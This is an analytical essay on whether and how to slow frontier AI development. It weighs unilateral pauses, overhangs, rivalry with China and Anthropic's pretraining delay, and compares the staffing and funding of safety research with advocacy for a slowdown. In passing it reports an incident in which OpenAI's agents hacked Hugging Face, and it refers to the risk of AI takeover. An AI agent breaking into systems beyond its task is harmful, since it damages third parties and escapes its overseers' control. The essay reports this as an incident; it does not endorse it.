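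The argument resumed in autumn 2026 over "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes it as the view that people at a leading AI company who think the company is reckless should quit and warn the media and governments. Alexander opposes it and wants to keep open a fallback in which the careful companies go as fast as they can, then use their lead to make the system safe before releasing it at the last possible moment. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that in practice this is the same plan as an openly nationalist race, since both amount to good people accelerating before bad people do.

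The two sides are closer than that suggests. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety. The two sides disagree about what to do if both fail.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle option in which a company unilaterally stops capabilities research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if the others don't follow. A hypothetical example shows why the option to resume matters. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if the careful company stays in front, 60% if a rival takes the lead, and 90% if everyone pauses. If the company stops for good, it needs a two-thirds chance that the others will follow for stopping to be worthwhile. If it can resume, and a failed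 attempt carries only a 10% risk of losing the lead for good, a one-in-six chance is enough.

Irving concedes that the condition has a drawback. To keep its promise, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really followed, and companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence.

Anthropic has argued that a unilateral pause would achieve little because it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*). That is probably true of a long pause, but one shorter than the company's lead needn't change the front-runner.

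### Idle chips and stored-up ideas

Another objection is that a pause only stores up potential progress, called an overhang. If companies stop training large models but keep buying chips and improving their methods, they can jump ahead when the pause ends. In the worst case, they end up where they would have been anyway, but through a sudden jump instead of a gradual rise that people could adapt to.

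Some proposals try to avoid this problem. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a fixed wait before a company may use a new model for its own work, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The wait starts when the developer sends an auditor a fingerprint of the model. Training can continue during the wait, partly because stopping it would let untried methods pile up. A cap on computing power, which Grace also listed, would leave fewer idle chips available for a jump.

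Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms is harder to monitor than chips, so any computing power that escapes a treaty becomes steadily more useful. If, for example, 5% of the world's AI chips escaped control and better algorithms doubled what a chip can do each year, then after a little over four years the escaped chips could do as much as all the world's AI chips could when the treaty began. That would limit how long a chip treaty could stay effective, though four years is much longer than any delay that companies have arranged so far.

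### Rivals abroad

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown in the United States alone could therefore last about a year at most before using up that lead. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He instead wants to slow down only as far as the lead allows, work with China on safety, and keep export controls on chips.

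In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and can afford reasonable precautions, but considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". Lifland thinks that getting risk very low would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead would allow, so it would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as safely possible.

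Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has published such a plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that it would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The group also thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down, with almost no preparation.

Having the legal power to slow AI development doesn't make a government willing to use it. There are a few signs of movement. Amodei credits the White House with setting up an incident hotline with China and with an accord that recommends placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, but neither limits the speed of AI development. Grace noted in 2022 that if China were the only thing stopping the United States from agreeing to slow down, China would be in an excellent position to propose a slowdown, and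 hardly anyone in her circles was thinking about China's side of a negotiation.

Carlsmith supports trying hard for restraint, but worries about what a successful deal would look like. A treaty that only requires a halt is simpler than one that also allows safety research and sets rules for when AI development may continue. The more complex treaty might require countries to share secret methods, and could concentrate control of AI among very few actors.

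### Now, later, or never again

Someone who accepts that a slowdown is possible may still want to save it for the last stretch before AGI, when Larsen and colleagues thought extra time was worth most. Grace thought this plausible but was unsure. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against waiting until the last moment, because the means of slowing down may be weaker than expected. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so a plan to stop when the case fails is likely to end up approving models without good evidence of safety.

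Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks the time for saving resources for later is nearly over. He expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows AI development. He therefore thinks that in many of the scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment, only a pause or hard slowdown within 6 to 12 months would prevent catastrophe. He would pressure the companies and California first. He thinks Washington would act in time only after an incident about ten times as severe as this summer's, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

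The opposite fear is that a pause would never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that investment drives most current progress and investors are easily discouraged, so a pause would probably become an AI winter, a long period without funding or interest. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this baffling and compares it to a person on fire refusing help for fear of never being warm again.

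Grace is more convincing here. An investment slump would leave the chips, the published methods and the commercial demand in place, and the people who feared a permanent halt could still argue against it. But a long pause could also delay cures and cause many deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Grace thinks AI built for narrow medical uses could continue during a pause, which would reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

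### What Anthropic's delay bought

Anthropic's delay is a rare case in which a leading developer has slowed itself and outsiders have estimated the effect. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next generation of models. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

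Lifland's estimate of two to three days is a small fraction of that. The difference is the overhang problem on a small scale, so a company can announce a delay that sounds large but sets it back little. One reader under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had reached a point in its normal cycle where it had other work for its chips. Another answered that Anthropic was also moving many researchers to safety work, and a third said that somebody would expose a sham.

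The estimate of two or three days may understate the benefit because it measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security and alignment work before a particular model exists makes that model safer, even if the frontier barely slows.

Slowing the use of new models in research seems to do more. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it did so throughout the rapid phase of AI progress, Lifland expects the full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence. In the model, research continues during each wait with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly worse, so even long waits have limited effects.

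Amodei's target is larger. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In the 60-day case that Gould and Bostock modelled, each day of waiting adds about two days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, an extra year would require a wait of almost six months, and two years would require nearly twelve. Both waits are far longer than the 60 to 90 days he proposes, though he would let a government agency extend that period.

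These forecasts estimate how long a delay would last but not how much it would reduce risk. We can estimate that roughly by taking Amodei's claim to mean that a two-year delay would halve a 20% risk, and assuming that the crucial safety work is equally likely to finish in any month of the delay. Each month would then reduce the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, and the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would reduce it by 1.7. If Lifland is right that the safety work needs many years, and a ten-year delay would bring the same reduction, each month would reduce the risk by a fifth as much.

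On Amodei's version, even Anthropic's delay of two or three days reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 340 in a million, roughly seven times the highest earlier estimate for a whole safety career. Counting researcher-years, the same delay was equivalent to two or three extra researchers. The methods rely on quite different guesses, so it's mildly reassuring that their results are so close. To match the highest career estimate, a campaigner would have needed to raise the chance of the delay happening by about 14 percentage points.

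## Which is more neglected now, safety research or slowing AI?

Far fewer people work full-time on campaigning to slow AI than on safety research. In 2025 about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on AI governance, policy and advocacy. The groups whose main aim was to halt or slow AI had about 35 staff in total. Money is harder to compare, because supporters of AI regulation put tens of millions of dollars into US politics in 2026, and some of the rules they want would not slow AI.

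### Safety researchers since 2018

Early counts of AI safety researchers depend heavily on the method. In 2020 *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* reported that 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, of whom 37 worked on safety full-time. It also cited a review of the research published in 2019, which covered about 110 researchers, and a database of 778 names, many inactive or working on other existential risks.

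*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) collected several later guesses of the number of full-time technical researchers, which were about 50 in 2020, fewer than 100 in 2021, and between 100 and 200 in 2022. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours was at the bottom of the 2022 range. He counted about ten groups of about ten researchers each, or about 100 people, up from about 30 in 2017.

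McAleese listed the organisations trying to reduce existential risk from AI and estimated the number of full-time researchers at each from staff pages, employees' answers, published papers and LinkedIn. He estimated that 277 people (range 99 to 558) did technical research and 86 (range 41 to 203) did governance and other non-technical work, which he rounded to 300 and 100. The largest technical entry was 80 people outside the listed organisations. After a reader noticed that an earlier version had counted some of them twice, McAleese checked the names one by one.

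80,000 Hours soon raised its estimate from 300 to 400. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, combined three methods and gave a 90% range of 200 to 1,000. He estimated 196 technical researchers from a database of safety organisations, 267 from an adapted version of McAleese's table, and 580 from a method that also credits a share of academic computer science. He left out people still in training and work that might help only indirectly. Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and thought more work was not worthwhile, because the field would be highly neglected with either 300 or 400 people.

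McAleese had expected there to be 1,000 technical researchers by about the end of the decade. When he next counted, in September 2025, he found 620 people doing technical work and 489 doing non-technical work, or about 1,100 in total. He estimated that the number of technical researchers was growing by 21% a year.

Some of the growth since 2022 comes from more generous counting. The count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence rose from 4 people to 25, although someone who works there thought that only about a quarter of its work concerned advanced AI. The technical list also includes one organisation twice, with 10 staff and with 40. But the undercounts are probably larger. A researcher at a Berkeley centre said it had about 18 staff, not the 10 listed, and that the list misses Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety without using the label. The new data also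 show more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2022 version showed fewer than 50. If each count finds people the last one missed, the 2025 figure is probably too low as well.

The supply of newcomers is growing faster than the field. About 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish research fellowships, the usual way in, in 2026. If a quarter of them took full-time safety jobs, the field would grow by about half in a year. But organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise beginners, so many hire only people who can already work alone. Technical safety research therefore lacks experienced researchers much more than it lacks people who want to do it. Another junior applicant probably adds less than the 1/x rule suggests, and another good research manager probably adds more.

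### Safety staff at the AI companies

The 2025 count gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about 105 safety staff in total, including those who work on governance. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave a much larger figure and still found it alarming. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

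The two totals differ mainly because "safety" can mean several kinds of work. Olson's tally includes about 200 people at OpenAI, where the 2025 count has 25. A company may use the word for staff who block abusive users or test a chatbot for offensive answers, which has little to do with controlling an AGI. Replacing the 105 with 373 raises the whole field from 1,100 to about 1,370, so even the higher count doesn't change its order of magnitude. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 technical employees to work that includes alignment may matter more, since the 2025 count gave the company only 40 safety staff.

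The 3.4% is an average across very different companies. xAI reportedly had two or three safety staff, so one more person would have increased its team by a half or a third.

### Capabilities research

The usual figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers goes back at least to 2022, when Todd put the number at more than 100,000. McAleese thought the true number was far lower, because he would count only people who push the most advanced systems forward. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* puts the number of academic computer scientists who worked on AI in 2020 at between 84,000 and 103,000, which is close to the broad figure. Most of those academics had no direct part in building the most capable models.

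Robert Wiblin, who scored AI risk for 80,000 Hours in 2016, gives a much narrower count. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), he writes that only "a few thousand" technical experts know how to pursue superintelligence. The leading companies' workforce of 11,000 falls in between, though it includes salespeople and lawyers.

Computing power is another way to measure effort. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. In an invented but plausible example, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) has a company use 64% of all its computing power for capabilities research, 4% for other research including safety, and most of the rest for customers.

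| Measure of effort | Capabilities | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers worldwide, broad count | 100,000 | 1,100 | 91 to 1 |
| Staff of four leading companies | about 10,600 | 373 | 28 to 1 |
| Anthropic's research computing, one week in July 2026 | 94% | 6% | 16 to 1 |
| Larsen and Dean's example company | 64% | 4% | 16 to 1 |
| Experts able to pursue superintelligence, against technical safety researchers | about 3,000 | 600 | 5 to 1 |

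The last row is unfair to capabilities research because it compares only the most able people on one side with everyone on the other. The third row treats all of Anthropic's non-safety research as capabilities work, which slightly overstates the ratio. Anthropic may also devote more to safety than its rivals. Still, the ratio in every row is far below the 2014 ratio of several hundred to one or more.

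None of these measures covers the whole AI industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Many of the remaining chips presumably run existing products, but some support research that the leading companies later use.

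### The academics again

Safety research is even less neglected if universities already do a great deal of useful safety work. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* concludes that academics outside the dedicated safety groups contribute at least as much as those groups, to within an order of magnitude, even after it discounts their work by 80%. It lists nine relevant academic advances since 2000, including methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour and for training a system against deliberately misleading inputs.

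Buck Shlegeris, who later led the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that the post's list of academic advances counted against its argument. The post names nine advances from about two decades of academic work, then mentions two from the dedicated groups in 2019 alone that seemed to him more important. He guessed that the dedicated groups did about 70% of the valuable work, and gave the post about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He also doubted that academia's many senior professors were the advantage the post claimed, because most had no special insight into aligning an AGI.

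Shlegeris guesses that academics add about 43% to the dedicated field, which would raise the 2025 total from 1,100 people to about 1,570 and lower the broad ratio from 91 to 64. If academics contribute as much as the dedicated field does, the ratio falls to about 45. The two sides therefore differ by only a factor of 1.4 on the ratio, which is what matters for neglectedness, though they disagree more about which academics deserve funding. Even by the post's account, safety would remain highly neglected compared with capabilities.

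The post also predicted that academia would come to dwarf the dedicated groups as AI safety became respectable. One commenter thought it plausible that companies would get involved and universities never would. So far the commenter has been closer to right about where dedicated jobs would appear, since four companies now have about a third as many safety staff as the whole field had in 2025.

### The people who campaign for a slowdown

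In the 2025 count, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to training the most powerful models, has 20 staff. ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, has ten, and MIRI has five people in advocacy, for a total of 35. Adding the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, brings the total to 45. Organisations that mainly do advocacy of any kind have 79 people in the count, about 7% of the field.

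If each of the 35 campaigners costs $100,000 a year, together they cost $3.5 million a year. Coefficient Giving has granted $36 million to Redwood Research, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That one grant would pay all 35 campaigners for about ten years.

These figures leave out volunteers. PauseAI depends on people who protest or write to politicians in their spare time, so its real workforce is larger than 20. The figures also undercount safety researchers, though to a lesser extent, because many students and hobbyists do safety research without pay.

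Big funders have mostly favoured work other than campaigning. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe AI safety philanthropy as an elite-led project focused on technical questions, unlike the mass movements around climate change and animal welfare. They trace this partly to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which treated alignment as a very hard technical problem, and partly to the community's closeness to a few large donors. If they are right, campaigning was neglected more because of who founded the field and what they were good at than because anyone had tried it and found that it failed.

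The concentration of money makes that kind of neglect more likely, because a gap in funding may reflect only the main funder's constraints. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks.

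The clearest appeal for more money is *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, November 2026), which calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates thinks the chance to slow AI will probably be brief, so groups need money within weeks. Gates also thinks organisations used to having little money may hesitate when they should act boldly. The appeal comes from insiders, since Gates founded a grassroots group, Humans in Control, and the groups wrote most of their own descriptions in the post. But the staff figures support the claim that campaigners have been short of money.

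### Money in elections

Political spending gives a very different impression. International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions To Get Lawmakers to* (2026) reports that researchers, technology workers and other individual donors were backing Democrats and Republicans who support stronger AI safeguards. Their opponents include Leading the Future, a political committee that began with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

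By mid-October, Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Hashim and Irwin (2026) concluded in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that committees supporting AI safety had become a major source of funding in the midterm elections.

If this political spending counts as work on slowing AI, that work gets more than five times what its 35 campaigners cost, and possibly much more. Most of the spending probably shouldn't count in full. A law requiring companies to report accidents would improve safety without necessarily delaying anything, and a candidate who supports such a law may oppose a pause. But legislators who take AI risk seriously are more likely to pass a slowdown later. A donor who thinks a fifth of the political money helps in this way would count several million dollars a year on top of the campaigners' funding, at least doubling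 the total.

### From research to a halt

MIRI reversed its strategy in January 2024. It announced that it would first try to persuade governments to agree on an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, with communicating the danger to the public as its second priority and technical research as its last. In the 2025 count, MIRI's ten-person technical group closes in 2024, and its five advocacy staff appear that year.

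The change is striking because Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had argued for research over politics in 2008. MIRI's leaders changed their minds because they had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without a halt, not because campaigning had fewer staff. In the three-factor framework, their estimate of tractability had changed, which would have been a reason to switch even if thousands of people had already been campaigning.

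Michael Dickens told donors that advocacy for a pause was more neglected than safety research. If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more person depends on the proportional increase in staff, which is 1/35 for the campaigning groups and 1/600 for technical research, a ratio of about 17 to 1. So if doubling technical research would remove one percentage point of risk, doubling the number of campaigners would need to remove only about 0.06 points for the next campaigner to match the next researcher. Dickens also doubts whether past safety research did good, and anyone who shares that doubt has even less reason to fund more of it, whatever the headcounts are.

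The 17 to 1 ratio relies on the same kind of reasoning that once favoured safety research, but the comparison is now with people trying to slow AI instead of the capabilities researchers they want to slow. It has the same weaknesses. If the election spending counts as slowdown spending, the advantage could shrink to a few to one or disappear. Campaign groups may also still be so small that the next person to join would mostly do set-up work.

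A different check doesn't assume logarithmic returns. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the share of a company's computing power that can go to capabilities at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In that extra year, 1,100 safety researchers would put in as much time as about 367 new researchers would over three years. For 35 campaigners to match 35 new researchers, they would have to raise the chance of such a delay by about ten percentage points. That's a lot for a group of that size, but not absurd if the government is already considering a slowdown. If the cap delayed AI by only a month, even a campaign certain to bring about the delay could not match the 35 researchers, because 1,100 researchers working for a month put in only about as much time as 31 new ones would over three years.

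### The case for putting research first

Supporters of research can accept all these headcounts and still fund more researchers. A pause is only as useful as the work people do during it. Research also produces evidence that campaigners use. Stan reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to investigate. If nobody had funded Redwood earlier, OpenAI might have had one fewer qualified group to call.

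Campaigning for a slowdown may also be less neglected than its payroll suggests, because some of the most influential people in AI now argue for one without being paid to. On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, and that calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to it. As an insider, Coxon may have done more to raise public awareness than a campaign group could in a year.

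In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask for a slowdown now. Developing those tools takes technical work, such as finding ways to check what other countries' chips are doing, so a researcher might contribute to a slowdown by building them instead of campaigning.

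Wiblin draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the growth in public concern. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want AI developed more carefully, he argues, but few people treat it as one of their most important issues. He thinks the US government could easily stop the race to superintelligence if it made that its top priority, because building superintelligence requires rare experts and tens of billions of dollars' worth of specialised machines. On this view, the public needs to care more strongly about the issue, and campaigners are the people who can persuade them to. He may be too optimistic about how much a government would do for voters who hold an opinion but rarely vote on it, though politicians do fear being blamed for a disaster after ignoring warnings about it.

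A more troubling objection is that campaigning could speed AI up. People who hear that AGI will be extremely powerful may decide that their country has to build it before a rival does. Governments that know little about AGI might restrict AI because voters worry about jobs, children or deepfakes, and a government that fully understood the danger might negotiate a halt. Campaigning could do the most harm if it leaves officials in between, aware of how much power AGI would bring but seeing China as the threat rather than the AI itself.

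This is a serious worry about messages that stress power and national rivalry. It applies less to campaigns that present AI itself as the danger, and there is no good record of how often those backfire. Leading the Future was founded to discourage AI regulation, but its troubles suggest industry opposition hasn't overwhelmed the advocates so far. Campaigners are probably safest explaining why nobody can control the technology before explaining what it could do for whoever controls it.

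### What safety leaders wanted in 2026

In February 2026, 59 people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leaders working on existential risk, agreed to share their survey answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Half expected AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, by 2033.

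The organisers asked which of 14 kinds of work should get significantly more resources and let each person choose up to three. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States were chosen most often. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by only 15% of the 58 people who answered, or about nine.

Respondents also rated whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to particular risks, on a scale from −2 (fewer) to +2 (more). The average was +0.78 for people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. The average was −0.14 for AI systems taking over, the risk that most technical safety research addresses. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

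This is good evidence that many leaders no longer saw technical research as the best use of the next dollar. It is weaker evidence about slowing AI, which was not a separate option. Advocacy could mean campaigning for a pause, but it could equally mean campaigning for safety tests or liability laws. One respondent wanted to add a category for a slowdown or pause and give it "much more", arguing that it would be difficult but the alternatives looked fragile.

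A critic argued that the organisers had invited people who already broadly agreed and had circulated essays on the risk of human power grabs before the survey. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays. Another critic wanted the strongest dissenters included, such as those at PauseAI and MIRI. Without them, the survey would tend to understate support for a pause. The question about risks was also ambiguous. Some people may have divided a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another, while others may have wanted more for every risk.

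The summit's participants broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money. If so, the choice between research and campaigning is different for people giving money and people giving time. Money for campaigning can go to existing groups that say they could use it within weeks, while money for research often has to wait for someone qualified to spend it. For a person with rare research skills, research may be the better choice.

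### A funding boom tied to AI stocks

More money may be coming for both sides. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, has projected that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, Stan reports. The projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and Anthropic has since done so. If only 1% of that money went to AI safety, it would amount to $400 million a year, more than a hundred times the cost of the 35 campaigners.

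The source of the money could affect whether it goes to safety research or to slowing AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed AI safety funding is to a fall in the value of AI companies, and suspects that major donors already have much of their wealth tied to AI. A successful slowdown could lower those companies' share prices and so shrink the budget for the research it was meant to allow time for. Donors whose wealth depends on AI also have a financial reason to prefer research to a halt, even if they try to ignore it. One commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because money for safety would be less valuable in a world where AI had stalled.

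### When AI systems do the research

These headcounts leave out work done by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in July, twice as much as safety, though the two categories may overlap. Anthropic wants the public to be able to follow such figures, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power.

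To include this work in the earlier calculation, let A be the AI research labour on capabilities and B the AI research labour on safety, each expressed as an equivalent number of human researchers. Joining safety research is then worth this many times as much as leaving capabilities research:

(C + A) ÷ (S + B)

The break-even delay becomes T ÷ (S + B). If AI systems do as much work as humans in each field, the ratio stays at 91, but the break-even delay falls from one day to half a day, because a slowdown also gives more time to the AI systems doing safety research. If AI systems do as much work as humans in capabilities but nothing useful in safety, the ratio doubles to 182 and the break-even delay stays at one day.

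AI is probably speeding up capabilities research more than safety research at present. An independent group found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). AI labour is only one possible cause, since the company also had more staff and chips. But a new model's test score is easier to check than an argument about its safety, so AI systems are likely to speed up capabilities work first. At the 2026 summit, some participants treated automated safety research as a workable plan, while others doubted that it differed much from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

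Once AI does much of the research, the scarce resource is computing power, and hiring one more person doesn't change how a company divides it. If safety gets 6% of a company's research computing, it also gets 6% of the AI systems doing research, however many people the company hires. A donor can pay a safety researcher's salary but can't pay for a large share of a leading company's chips, so managers and governments have much more influence over this part of the safety field than donors do.

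Safety research also becomes harder to separate from slowing AI. Larsen and Dean would require companies to disclose how they use their computing power, let outside auditors check, and shift much of it away from capabilities research. In their example, the share of computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while other research rises from 4% to 11% and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The ratio of capabilities to safety computing drops from 16 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. A single rule would slow AI and nearly triple the computing power for safety research, which no hiring programme could do in the same time.

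Companies would have to decide how much computing to promise for safety before they know which safety methods work. Gan finds that committing early does little harm in his model, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. That exception matters because a company could stay under the cap by applying the safety label to work that makes its models more useful.
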